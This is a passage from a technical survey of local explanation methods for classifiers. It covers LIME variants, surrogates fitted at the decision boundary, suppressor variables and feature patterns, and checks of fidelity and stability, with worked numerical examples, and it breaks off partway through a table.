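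Laugel and colleagues argue that narrowing the kernel is not enough, because the input may be the wrong place to centre the neighbourhood. In the arch example, suppose the training data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each feature, and LIME fits its surrogate to the score itself with many samples and the default kernel width. The samples cluster around (0, 0) and the weights favour points near (0.5, 0), which together have the same effect as a neighbourhood centred on (0.32, 0). For this score, a linear fit to a symmetric neighbourhood has the same coefficients as the gradient at its centre, so the surrogate's coefficients are (0.64, 1).

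| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular LIME with its default width | 0.64 | 1 |
| Gradient at the input, (0.5, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Normal at the nearest boundary point, (0.885, 0.217) | 1.77 | 1 |

Narrowing the kernel moves the centre of the neighbourhood towards the input and the coefficient of x1 towards 1, while widening it moves the centre towards the average of the data and the coefficient towards 0. No width produces a coefficient of 1.77, because that would require the neighbourhood to be centred at the boundary.

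Laugel and colleagues therefore search for the boundary before fitting a surrogate. Their method, Local Surrogate, generates points in a growing sphere around the input until one falls in the other class. It then draws points uniformly from a second sphere around that point, labels them with the classifier and fits the surrogate to the labels. The second sphere contains both classes, while a sphere around the input might contain only one.

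They compared the methods by how well each surrogate reproduced the classifier's labels in a small sphere around the input, using AUC, a measure of how well a score separates two classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On data about credit card defaults, LIME averaged 0.67 with its default kernel width and 0.70 with a narrower width tuned to the data, while Local Surrogate averaged 0.85. On tennis match statistics, the scores were 0.85, 0.83 and 0.98, in the same order. The half-moons provide weaker support for Local Surrogate, which scored 0.97 there, against 0.96 for LIME with the narrower width.

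The comparison is fair in that it tests every method on the same region, centred on the input rather than the boundary. However, as Laugel and colleagues acknowledge, the test is informative only if that region reaches the boundary. If an input is deep inside its class, all points in a small neighbourhood around it have the same label, so the surrogate has nothing to separate.

### Decision boundary approximation

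Filling a sphere with samples works for two features but not for fifty, because the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Vlassopoulos and colleagues propose decision boundary approximation (DBA), a method for two-class classifiers that scales better. They give two reasons for explaining the boundary and ignoring the probabilities. First, developers usually train classifiers to get the class right, so the probabilities are often inaccurate. Second, a person who is refused a mortgage may not care what would have lowered their estimated probability of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but probably does care what would have changed the decision. The second reason is weaker where the probability itself has consequences, such as when a bank uses it to set an interest rate.

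The simplest version of DBA is for tables of standardised features. It first finds the training points that the classifier puts in the other class and takes those closest to the input, up to 1,000 in the experiments. The straight line from the input to each of these points must cross the boundary. To find a crossing, the method tests the midpoint of the line, keeps the half whose ends fall in different classes, and repeats. Ten repetitions narrow the crossing down to about a thousandth of the line's length.

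Suppose the training data for the arch example include two positive points, (1.3, 0.4) and (0.5, 1.5). The line from (0.5, 0) to the first crosses the boundary at about (0.896, 0.198), a distance of 0.442, and the line to the second crosses it at (0.5, 0.75), a distance of 0.75. DBA keeps the closer crossing, which is almost as close as the true nearest point. It searches one line per training point, regardless of the number of features, but it needs access to the training data, and its accuracy depends on whether a training point lies in roughly the right direction.

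Next, DBA creates two corner points for every feature by moving the crossing up and down in that feature by the same amount. It generates samples as random weighted averages of the corners, so they vary in every feature and fall on both sides of the boundary. The classifier labels the samples, and DBA gets the coefficients from a logistic regression, which fits a linear boundary between the two classes. DBA repeats this with the corners at several distances from the crossing and keeps the coefficients whose direction gives the shortest path from the input to the boundary.

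For images, straight-line distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity, since a small shift of an object changes many pixels. Vlassopoulos and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from it. They run the line searches and the sampling in the space of these lists, which they call the latent space. The user labels some images with meaningful attributes, such as "smiling" or "blurry", and simple models learn to predict each attribute from the compressed image. The final regression uses the predicted attributes as its features. Because the explanation depends on the quality of the autoencoder, they explained only images that the classifier put in the same class after reconstruction, about 90% of them.

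The first test of this version used artificial flowers, for which the true boundary was known. A program drew each image from five numbers, such as petal length and colour, and two linear conditions on those numbers determined the class. A neural network learned to classify the images with 98.75% accuracy. Each explanation's score was the higher of the cosines between its direction and those of the two true boundaries, with 1 being a perfect match. Over 50 test images, DBA averaged 0.925, compared with 0.719 for a version of LIME working in the same latent space and 0.640 for CEM-MAF, which generates a similar image from the other class.

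On photographs of celebrities, where the classifier separated smiling women from everyone else, the average distance to the boundary was 2.0 along DBA's directions and 2.1 along the LIME variant's. Both methods also showed that the classifier responded to blurriness and open mouths, which it should have ignored.

The paper compares DBA with LIME and MAPLE on tabular data. MAPLE fits a linear model to training points that a random forest treats as similar to the input. The table gives the average distance from the input to the boundary along each method's direction.

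| Data set | DBA | LIME | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Breast cancer | 2.03 | 2.57 | 4.68 |
| Arrhythmia | 1.03 | 2.92 | 8.92 |
| Accent recognition | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.15 |

DBA's direction always crossed the boundary, whereas LIME's missed it for 9.9% of the arrhythmia patients and MAPLE's missed it for 29.3% of the breast cancer cases. Comparing distances favours DBA, because DBA chooses how widely to spread its samples by minimising the same quantity. Vlassopoulos and colleagues also point out that LIME and MAPLE aim to approximate probabilities near the input, so they would be expected to do worse at finding the boundary. The flower experiment is stronger evidence because it compares the coefficients with a known answer.

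Two methods can also give contradictory explanations when their average distances are similar. On data about heart disease, the average distances were 1.18 for DBA and 1.30 for LIME. For one patient, however, DBA gave the number of major vessels a large positive influence on the predicted probability of disease, and LIME gave it a large negative one. Vlassopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the different aims of the two methods. Either sign could correctly describe the classifier in the place where it was computed, so a reader who does not know which place the explanation describes could draw the wrong conclusion.

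The first step of DBA, which was introduced in the master's thesis *Decision Boundary Approximation* (Vlassopoulos, 2019), finds a point on the decision boundary. This point is also a kind of counterfactual, an input very like the original at which the decision is about to change. The thesis also applies DBA to handwritten digits and reports that its explanations can include pen strokes absent from the image. LIME cannot produce these because it only deletes parts of the image.

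The nearest boundary point is not always unique. From (0, 0) in the arch example, the points (0.707, 0.5) and (−0.707, 0.5) are equally close, with normals (1.41, 1) and (−1.41, 1). A boundary method has to pick one, and its choice determines the sign of x1's coefficient. The gradient at (0, 0) is (0, 1), which gives x1 no importance, although both shortest paths out of the class require changing it.

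### Bracketing the boundary with adversarial pairs

Most of the LIME variants listed in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) keep a linear surrogate, but the paper's own variant replaces it with a decision tree that has softened splits. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025, accepted at KDD 2026) keeps the linear surrogate and changes the sample, which it builds with adversarial attacks. These are algorithms that look for the smallest change to an input that alters the classifier's prediction.

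ABLE creates 150 neighbours of the input by adding small random noise to it. For each neighbour, one attack finds a nearby point in another class, and a second attack starts from that point and returns to the original class. The two resulting points form a pair with the boundary between them. ABLE then fits a logistic regression to all the pairs, which serves as the explanation. In the arch example, with noise of up to 0.2 and ideal attacks, the pairs would straddle the arch between about x1 = 0.77 and x1 = 0.99, and a straight line through that stretch has a normal of about (1.76, 1).

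Khadka and colleagues tried four attacks. Three follow the network's gradient, and the fourth, HopSkipJump, only queries the classifier, so it needs no access to the model's internals. They tested ABLE on six public data sets, covering credit default, income, breast cancer, mushrooms, cars and forest cover, and trained three types of neural network on each. The baselines were LIME and three of its variants. GLIME draws samples directly from the weighted neighbourhood, USLIME gives priority to points where the classifier is uncertain, and CALIME creates samples consistent with the causal relations between features.

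Khadka and colleagues measured fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the classifier's probabilities that the surrogate reproduces. The four versions of ABLE averaged between 0.831 and 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME and GLIME, 0.516 for USLIME and 0.612 for CALIME. The best version of ABLE beat every baseline in 16 of the 18 combinations of data and network. Taking the best of four versions favors ABLE only slightly, since the version with the highest average beats every baseline in 15 of the 18 on its own. The exceptions involve TabNet, a network for which they suspect that the attacks have trouble finding small changes.

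A more serious problem is that Khadka and colleagues tested the methods on different regions. They evaluated ABLE on points within 0.2 of the input and each baseline on samples from its own neighbourhood, which for LIME is much wider. A linear function usually fits better over a smaller region, so part of the gap between 0.906 and 0.502 may come from the size of the regions. Vlassopoulos and colleagues declined to compare fidelity across methods for this reason. The results show that a linear function fitted at the boundary can predict probabilities well in a small region around the input, but not how well LIME would do in that region.

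The extra accuracy takes little additional time. The fastest attack took 0.12 to 0.48 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 for LIME, and the slowest took about four seconds. The five most important features stayed mostly the same when Khadka and colleagues added slight noise to the input, but this was true of every baseline except CALIME.

ABLE also handles more than two classes. The first attack may end in any other class, the second must return to the original one, and the surrogate has a set of coefficients for every class. Which classes are compared then depends on which boundary is close. In the lending example, every neighbour within 0.2 of the rejected applicant is at most 0.7 from Refer and at least 0.8 from Approve. If the attacks find the smallest changes, all the pairs straddle the boundary between Reject and Refer, whose normal is (0, 2), and the sample contains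 no approved applications. The explanation would give all the weight to credit history and none to income. It would explain why the applicant was rejected rather than referred, even if the applicant asked about approval. To explain the boundary with Approve, the search has to discard points in any other class, and it would then end near (1, 0), where the normal is (2, 0).

### Boundary normals in a neural network

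In a neural network, one can compute the gradient directly at a boundary point, without a surrogate. Wang and colleagues analyse when this gradient differs from the one at the input. Their piecewise linear networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero until their input becomes positive and then increase linearly. The network's linear function changes only where a unit switches on or off, so the decision boundary consists of flat pieces whose normals can differ.

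The gradient at the input describes the score only in the linear region that contains the input. Take the score x1 + 3·max(0, x2 − 0.2) − 1, which has one ReLU unit, and the input (0, 0). The unit is off at this input, so the gradient is (1, 0), which is the normal of a piece of the boundary one unit away at x1 = 1. Above x2 = 0.2 the unit is on and the score becomes x1 + 3·x2 − 1.6. This region contains another piece of the boundary, with normal (1, 3), only 0.51 from the input. The gradient gives x2 no importance, although x2 has three times the weight of x1 at the nearest boundary. In larger networks the gradient may not be the normal of any piece of the boundary, because the local linear formula can reach zero only outside the region where it holds.

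Wang and colleagues also prove that if the gradient changes by at most λ for every unit of distance from the input, it differs from the normal at the nearest boundary point by at most λ times the distance to that point. In the arch example, λ is 2 and the distance is 0.442, so the limit is 0.88. The actual difference, between (1, 1) and (1.77, 1), is 0.77. The gradient is a good substitute for the normal if the boundary is close or the gradient changes slowly.

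Wang and colleagues therefore expected the gradient at the input and the gradient at the boundary to agree more closely in robustly trained networks. Developers train such a network on images that an attack has altered to cause mistakes, which tends to smooth the score. The researchers compared the two gradients for 1,500 ImageNet photographs. Finding the exact nearest boundary point is computationally intractable, so they ran several attacks and kept the closest result. The average difference between the gradients was 8.48 for a standard network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three robust ones.

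The boundary was several times farther from the input in the robust networks, so closeness to the boundary cannot explain the agreement. But the comparison has two weaknesses. The measure depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, so a network with smaller gradients gets a better score even if the angles are the same. The attacks on the standard network succeeded for only 72.1% of the images, and for the rest the supposed boundary point was where the search had stopped.

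Wang and colleagues define their boundary explanation as the gradient of the predicted class's logit at the boundary point. With several classes, however, the normal to the boundary is the gradient of the margin between the two classes that tie there. In the lending example, the nearest boundary point is (0, 0.5), where the gradient of the Reject logit is (0, 0) and the normal is (0, 2).

Wang and colleagues also checked whether boundary explanations of images highlight the right object, using rectangles that people had drawn around it. In a standard network, 47% of the positive importance fell inside the rectangle, both for the gradient at the nearest boundary point and for the gradient at the input. They conclude that one piece of boundary may provide too little information. Their preferred method averages the gradients along the line from the boundary point to the input and multiplies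 the result by the difference between the two images. It placed 54% inside the rectangle in the standard network and 74% in a robust one. Wang and colleagues note that the rectangles are an imperfect standard, since some miss relevant objects and others include a lot of background. A classifier may also rely on the background, in which case a faithful explanation should place importance outside the rectangle.

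## Reading the coefficients as feature importance

A linear explanation gives each feature one coefficient, whichever number it approximates and wherever it does so. The coefficient is the rate at which the approximated number changes when that feature increases and the others stay the same. Many readers take the coefficients as a ranking of importance, but their meaning is narrower than that.

The sign of a coefficient depends on which number the explanation approximates. For the rejected applicant in the lending example, income has a coefficient of −0.120 for the probability of Reject and 0.120 for the probability of any other outcome. Both mean that a higher income makes rejection less likely.

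The size of a coefficient is a rate. As Mittelstadt and colleagues explain, a weight gives the approximate effect of a small change in a feature. The coefficients for income and credit history are 0.120 and 0.326, so raising credit history by 0.1 should lower the probability of Reject by about 0.033, and the exact fall is 0.034. These coefficients do not mean that credit history accounts for 73% of the rejection, and they do not show whether the applicant's current credit history helped or hurt the application.

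### Sensitivity and contribution

A coefficient measures sensitivity, which concerns what would happen if a feature changed. Someone who asks why a feature was important may instead want to know its contribution, which is how much the feature's present value raised or lowered the score. Calculating a contribution requires a baseline, a reference value r for each feature:

contribution = w · (x − r)

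For a linear score, the contributions of all the features add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's.

Sensitivity and contribution can rank the features in opposite orders. Suppose a second lender either approves or rejects each application, and approves it if 3·x1 + x2 − 2 is positive, where x1 is income and x2 is credit history, both standardised. An applicant at (0.2, 2) scores 0.6, so the lender approves the loan.

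| Quantity | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 3 | 1 |
| Contribution, compared with an average applicant at (0, 0) | 0.6 | 2 |
| Contribution, compared with an applicant at (1, 1) | −2.4 | 1 |

Income has three times the coefficient of credit history, but compared with an average applicant, this person's long credit history did more than their income to secure the loan. Compared with an applicant at (1, 1), this person's income again has the larger effect, but it counts against them.

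The rejected applicant in the original lending example has an average income and an average credit history. If the baseline is the average applicant, both contributions are zero because the applicant matches the baseline. Comparing applicants with that baseline can explain why a result differs from the average one, but not why the lender rejects average applicants.

Several popular methods report contributions. SHAP divides the classifier's output among the features using a game theory rule for sharing a payoff among players. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows that for a linear classifier whose features average zero, the version of SHAP that treats features as independent gives each feature its coefficient times its value. The baseline is then the average input. Integrated gradients, which the paper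 also analyses, extends the idea to curved scores. It averages the gradient along a line from a baseline to the input and multiplies the result by the difference between the two. Wang and colleagues preferred the same calculation for images, but integrated gradients can start from any baseline.

In the arch example, where the score is x2 + x1² − 1, the gradient at (0.5, 0) has equal components for the two features. Integrated gradients with (0, 0) as the baseline gives x1 a contribution of 0.25 and x2 a contribution of 0, because x2 equals its baseline value. With the nearest boundary point, (0.885, 0.217), as the baseline, the contributions are −0.53 for x1 and −0.22 for x2. These add up to the input's score of −0.75 because the score at the boundary is zero.

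Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that the choice of baseline is often arbitrary. Setting a word count to zero makes sense, but a loan model needs a valid salary, and it is unclear which salary to use as the baseline. With images, a uniform grey baseline makes grey pixels appear to have no effect. A blurred copy of the image keeps the colours and removes the fine texture, so colour appears to have no effect.

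In the text and image versions of LIME, a coefficient is already a contribution, and the baseline is whatever replaces a missing component. An early version of *LIMETREE* shows how much the replacement can matter. A neural network classified a photograph as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. When the researchers hid all but one of the image's segments by filling each hidden segment with its own average colour, the probability was still 77%. When they filled the hidden segments with black instead, the network's top two predictions were Siberian husky (59%) and chihuahua (17%). Average colours can leave the outlines of the hidden segments visible, which may be enough for the network to recognise the dog.

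### Units and standardised features

Changing a feature's units changes its coefficient but not its contribution. Suppose that for the second lender, one standard deviation is £10,000 of income or five years of credit history. With income in pounds and credit history in years, the coefficients are 0.0003 and 0.2, which makes credit history look far more important. Recording income in thousands of pounds multiplies its coefficient by 1,000, to 0.3, so income ranks first, although the model makes the same decisions. The applicant's income is £2,000 above average, so it contributes 0.6 in either unit (0.0003 × 2,000 or 0.3 × 2).

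Boundary normals depend on units too. Rescaling an axis leaves every applicant on the same side of the boundary, but it can change which direction is perpendicular to the boundary. The second lender's normal is (3, 1) in standardised units, but in pounds and years it is (0.0003, 0.2), which points almost entirely towards a longer credit history. The nearest counterfactual can also change with the units, because rescaling changes distances.

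The usual remedy is to standardise the features, as both lending examples do, so that each coefficient gives the effect of a change of one standard deviation. Comparing the coefficients then assumes that a change of one standard deviation in one feature is equivalent, in some relevant sense, to the same change in another, which may not be true. For example, an applicant might find a job that pays £10,000 more, but they can't add five years to their credit history in a month.

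The result also depends on which population is used to calculate the standard deviations. If the lender used national figures and incomes varied twice as much nationally as among its applicants, the standardised coefficient for income would double from 3 to 6 with no change to the model. Standardised coefficients also understate the effect of switching a yes-or-no feature. If 5% of applicants have defaulted before, the standard deviation of that feature is 0.22, so switching from "no" to "yes" is a change of 4.6 standard deviations and has 4.6 times the effect given by the standardised coefficient.

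According to *LIMETREE*, LIME's image coefficients are directly comparable because every segment's value ranges from 0 to 1. The shared range removes the problem of units, but replacing different segments can still change the image by very different amounts. As the paper notes, filling a nearly uniform segment with its average colour hardly alters it, so even a segment the network relies on could get a low coefficient.

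### Weight on a feature that carries no information

Even with every feature on a suitable scale, a large coefficient does not show that a feature is associated with the class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example with two sensors that record brain activity. One picks up the signal of interest along with a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the disturbance:

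x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

The best way to recover the signal is to compute x1 − x2, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor gets a weight as large in magnitude as the first, although its reading alone contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to find the features that do reflect the signal. The method multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how much each pair of features varies together. Suppose the signal and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1. Then x1 has a variance of 2, x2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1 because they share the noise. The multiplication gives

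(2·1 + 1·(−1), 1·1 + 1·(−1)) = (1, 0)

This vector is the pattern, and each entry is the covariance between a feature and the classifier's score. The entry for x2 is zero because x2 does not vary with the score. (The full formula also divides by the variance of the score, which is 1 here.) If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, the pattern is the same as the weights up to a constant factor. The pattern still depends on units, but rescaling a feature changes its entry and its weight in opposite directions. Recording income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds multiplies its weight by 1,000 and divides its entry in the pattern by 1,000.

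A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another example from the same paper, the two classes differ on average in x1 but not in x2, and the noise in the two features is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). Its score correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for x1 alone and 0.04 for x2 alone. Standardising would reduce the weight of x2 to 0.43 times that of x1, but x2 has no association with the class, and the pattern correctly gives it a value of zero.

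The sign of a weight can mislead in the same way. Suppose the second sensor also picks up half of the signal, so that x2 = noise + 0.5·signal. The signal then equals 2·x1 − 2·x2. The weight of x2 is negative, although x2 tends to rise with the signal.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their model, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients and has no connection with what they eat that morning. The best classifier for these figures has the logit

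0.4·glucose − 0.16·carbohydrates − 43.7

At a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is over 99.9% for a patient who skipped breakfast but only 21% for one who ate an average amount of carbohydrates (60 in the model), because breakfast explains much of the high reading. The negative coefficient on carbohydrates describes the classifier correctly, but someone who read it as a fact about diabetes would conclude that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

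A small weight can be equally misleading. *Multivariate age-related variations in quantitative MRI maps* reports that two types of brain measurement had small weights in a model that combined several, although each was significantly associated with age when analysed alone. A boundary direction describes how the model computes its score, so identifying the features associated with the class also requires information about the data.

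### What the model uses and what predicts the class

Wilming and colleagues extended the argument from weights to other kinds of explanation by deriving what common methods return for a classifier with one informative feature and one suppressor whose noise is correlated with it. In one of their settings, with a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is −1.01 times the informative feature's. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give the suppressor some importance, and the nearest counterfactual changes it too. The pattern gives it none, as do a few other methods that account for correlations in the data. The example is deliberately simple. Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the class, and they say the correct importance of a partly informative feature is unclear.

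Several of the same researchers want to rule out such results by definition. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically dependent on the label. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) require an explanation method to give importance only to features associated with the label. They argue that most practical uses of explanations assume this property. In LIME's flu example, the doctor may distrust a model that is working correctly if one of the listed symptoms is a suppressor. Similarly, if a hiring model has a nonzero weight on sex, we can't tell from the weight alone whether the model is exploiting an association between sex and job performance or removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature.

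They even question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. In the sensor example, a stronger heartbeat raises both readings equally and leaves x1 − x2 unchanged, so this noise doesn't affect the score. But changing x2 alone does affect the score, and a coefficient describes that kind of change.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts the pattern to local explanations. Its method, PatternLocal, starts with the weights of a linear surrogate, such as LIME's. It computes the surrogate's output for the training data, then measures how each feature varies with that output, giving more weight to points near the input. Gjølbye and colleagues point out that using the true labels instead would explain the task rather than the model.

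The paper illustrates the method with two independent signals, s1 and s2, and a noise term d. The features are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the class depends on the sign of s1·s2. A classifier can recover this product as (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3). At a point where s1 = 2 and s2 = 0.5, the gradient is (0.5, 2, 1.5), so x3, which is pure noise, gets more weight than x1. The pattern is proportional to (0.5, 2, 0).

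The pattern's second entry is close to zero only if the neighbourhood is wide. The derivation uses the covariances of the whole data set, but points in a narrow, round neighbourhood vary about equally in every direction, whatever the correlations elsewhere. In the two-sensor example, suppose the signal and noise are normally distributed and points are weighted by a bell curve with variance h². The local pattern is then proportional to (1, −1/(1 + h²)). The second entry is −0.01 when h² = 100 and −0.5 when h² = 1, and as the neighbourhood shrinks, the pattern approaches the linear model's weights, (1, −1). The correction is therefore unreliable for very local explanations.

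Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which the class depended on small geometric shapes placed over noise. PatternLocal marked the shapes more accurately than LIME and several gradient-based methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes or when the shapes changed position and orientation. In the hardest condition, with moving shapes and spatially correlated noise, two simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. The researchers tuned every method by comparing its explanations with the known answer, which makes the comparison fair but can't be done on real data. PatternLocal also needs training data near the input and works best when the images are aligned, as brain scans are.

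An engineer could reply that a faithful explanation should report what the model uses. If the second sensor fails, the classifier x1 − x2 gets worse, and an engineer who saw only the explanation (1, 0) would not expect this. Haufe and colleagues accept in the 2024 paper that a developer may want to know every feature the model uses, for example to remove the unused ones. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, separates questions about the data, the model and individual decisions. He treats a question about feature weights as one about the model, and "Why are most successful applicants male?" as one about the data. He also argues that complete answers to all three kinds of question need a causal model.

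The reply is right about coefficients, but the lending example shows that a pattern can mislead in the opposite direction. The margin between Approve and Reject has weights (2, 0). If income and credit history have a correlation of 0.5 among applicants, the pattern is (2, 1). Credit history gets half the importance of income because people with longer histories tend to earn more, yet changing credit history alone would not change the margin. Patterns help a scientist see where a signal appears, while coefficients show how the model would respond to a change. The two uses are easy to confuse in practice. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses patterns to identify the brain areas that contributed to a speech decoder's decisions, but a pattern can also highlight areas to which the decoder gives no weight.

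### Features that act together

Martin and Haufe object that patterns consider each feature separately and so miss information that exists only in a combination. Suppose the label records whether two coin tosses came out different. Neither toss alone helps predict the label, so both entries of the pattern are zero, although the two tosses together determine it. The best linear fit to all four outcomes also has two zero coefficients. Martin and Haufe propose a version of SHAP that considers combinations of features and calculates what would happen if someone set the other features by intervention. Setting the glucose reading by hand would break its link with diabetes, so breakfast gets no importance. The method requires a diagram of what causes what, which generally cannot be worked out from data alone.

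Mittelstadt and colleagues extend the bee and fly example to illustrate the problem of interactions. Someone who believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee will accept that it is a spider only if it has both eight legs and no wings. They ask whether the belief depends wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings or weakly on both.

A calculation shows why no linear explanation works well here. Suppose the probability of "spider" is 1 if both features change and 0 otherwise. Starting from the bee, changing either feature alone has no effect, so each gets an importance of 0. Starting from the spider, changing either feature back lowers the probability from 1 to 0, so each gets an importance of 1, and the importances add up to 2 although the actual difference is 1. A least-squares fit to all four combinations gives each feature 0.5, but it predicts a probability of 0.25 after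 one change and 0.75 after both, when the true values are 0 and 1.

Explanation methods differ in which of these combinations they emphasise. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, LIME gives more weight to combinations closer to the original input, SHAP averages over all the ways of adding a feature, and DeepLIFT considers only single changes from the original. They argue that none of these choices is better than the others in advance.

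The photograph of the Eskimo dog shows the same difficulty in a real classifier. LIME gave the two most important segments, which were adjacent, weights of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first visible, the probability of "Eskimo dog" was 77%. Revealing the second raised the probability by only 4 percentage points, to 81%, whereas a linear model with these weights would add 30 points and take it above 100%. (*LIMETREE* describes the two segments as "left out", which fits these figures only if it means that they were not occluded.) The segments probably contain overlapping evidence, so the second matters much more when the first is hidden. Its weight of 0.3 is an average over both cases and greatly overstates its effect when the first is already visible.

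## Testing whether the linear explanation holds

The coefficients alone do not show whether a linear function describes the classifier well near the input, but anyone who can query the classifier can test this. They can compare the linear surrogate with the classifier on new samples, repeat the fit, change the size of the neighbourhood, and move the input along the boundary direction to see whether the class changes where the surrogate predicts. An explanation can pass one of these checks and fail another because they detect different faults.

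### Fidelity on fresh samples

A surrogate can match the samples used to fit it without matching the classifier anywhere else. With one feature and two samples, a straight line fits perfectly whatever the classifier does, and with twenty features the same is true of 21 samples. The check therefore draws new samples from the same neighbourhood, queries the classifier on them and compares the answers with the surrogate's. The usual measure is

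R² = 1 − Σ[f(z) − g(z)]² / Σ[f(z) − m]²

where f(z) is the classifier's output for a sample z, g(z) is the surrogate's, and m is the classifier's average output over the samples. A perfect surrogate scores 1. One that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Another measure is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between f(z) and g(z).

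RMSE and R² are both worth computing. If the classifier's output barely changes in the neighbourhood, almost any surrogate has a small RMSE, and R² measures how much of that small variation the surrogate captured. Inside a single leaf of a decision tree, the output is constant, so there is no variation to explain and R² is undefined.

Linear surrogates often do badly on this check. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos trained neural networks with four hidden layers on eight tabular data sets and explained their outputs with a linear version of LIME. On the five classification tasks, the average R² ranged from 0.24 (handwritten digits) to 0.55 (irises), so the surrogate missed 45% to 76% of the variation. Two of the three regression tasks, where the network predicts a quantity, had much better fits, at 0.87 and 0.89, but the third, on California house prices, had an R² of only 0.30. Their definition of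 fidelity does not require testing the surrogate on new samples. Reusing the fitting samples would raise the score of a flexible surrogate more than that of a linear one, so it may have helped the tree-based method they propose, which beat the linear surrogate on seven of the eight data sets.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, compared LIME with LEMON and their own method, HF-LIME. They measured the RMSE of the predicted probabilities on 50,000 samples generated around each input. LIME and LEMON both fit a linear surrogate, but LEMON draws its samples directly from a ball around the input instead of reweighting distant ones. HF-LIME samples in the same way as LEMON but fits a piecewise linear function, which can bend where its pieces meet.

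With LIME's default kernel width, its RMSE in explaining a neural network ranged from 0.242 on diabetes data to 0.985 on breast cancer data. An RMSE of 0.985 is very high, because a surrogate that always predicted a probability of 0.5 would have an RMSE of at most 0.5. A least-squares fit with a constant term also can't do worse than the best constant on its own weighted samples, so the result suggests that LIME's samples were distributed very differently from the ones used to test the surrogate.

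LEMON's errors in the same five comparisons ranged from 0.145 to 0.321, and HF-LIME's from 0.139 to 0.308. For these networks, better sampling accounted for most of the improvement, and using a nonlinear surrogate added little. For random forests, the nonlinear surrogate also helped considerably. A low fidelity score can therefore mean that the samples came from the wrong region, which better sampling can fix, or that no linear surrogate would fit, which calls for a nonlinear one.

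As with ABLE and LIME, fidelity scores can be compared only if they are measured in the same region. If that region does not reach the boundary, we can learn little about the decision from the scores.

### Agreement between repeated runs

LIME generates altered copies of the input at random, so two runs on the same input give different coefficients. If coefficients change sign or features swap ranks between runs, the explanation partly reflects the random choice of copies. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure agreement by explaining the same input many times and averaging the cosine similarity between every pair of coefficient vectors.

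A high stability score rules out sampling noise but is not evidence that the surrogate is accurate. LIME's linear surrogates scored between 0.980 and 0.999 for stability on all eight data sets, including those with poor fidelity. For the handwritten digits, the stability was 0.980 but the R² was only 0.24, so LIME produced nearly the same inaccurate approximation each time. DLIME, a variant that fits its surrogate to a fixed cluster of training points instead of random samples, scored exactly 1.000 for stability on every data set, with an R² as low as 0.26.

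Two lists of coefficients can also have a high cosine even when they differ on the weaker features. The lists (3, 0.3) and (3, −0.3) have a cosine of 0.980, although the second feature counts for the class in one list and against it in the other. Someone who plans to tell an applicant about a particular feature should check how much that feature's coefficient varies across runs.

Using more copies reduces the noise in LIME's coefficients. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove that for a linear function the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so using four times as many copies halves it. The values the coefficients converge to can still be misleading.

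A narrow kernel needs many more copies, because most of them get almost no weight. Suppose there are ten standardised features, the input is at the average of the data, and a copy at distance D gets the weight exp(−D²/2ν²), where ν is the bandwidth. The formula for the average weight in the same paper then implies that 5,000 weighted copies are as useful as about 1,190 equally weighted ones for a bandwidth of 1, but only about 30 for a bandwidth of 0.5. Thirty copies are very few for estimating ten coefficients and a constant, so narrowing the neighbourhood can improve the approximation while making the results vary more between runs. Drawing the copies close to the input avoids this problem.

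### Agreement between neighbourhood widths

A surrogate can be stable across runs and still depend entirely on the size of its neighbourhood. Take a score with one feature,

f(x) = x³ − 3x

and explain it at x = 0, where the gradient is −3. Fitting a straight line by least squares over the interval from −h to h, with equal weight everywhere, gives the slope

∫x·f(x) dx / ∫x² dx = (2h⁵/5 − 2h³) / (2h³/3) = 3h²/5 − 3

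Like the score, the line is zero at x = 0. Its slope is negative for small h, zero when h is about 2.24, and positive for larger h. Suppose the classifier picks the positive class when the score is above 1. The last two columns give the point where each line reaches 1 and the true score there.

| Neighbourhood | Slope | R² | Line reaches 1 at x = | True score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −2.4 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.18 |
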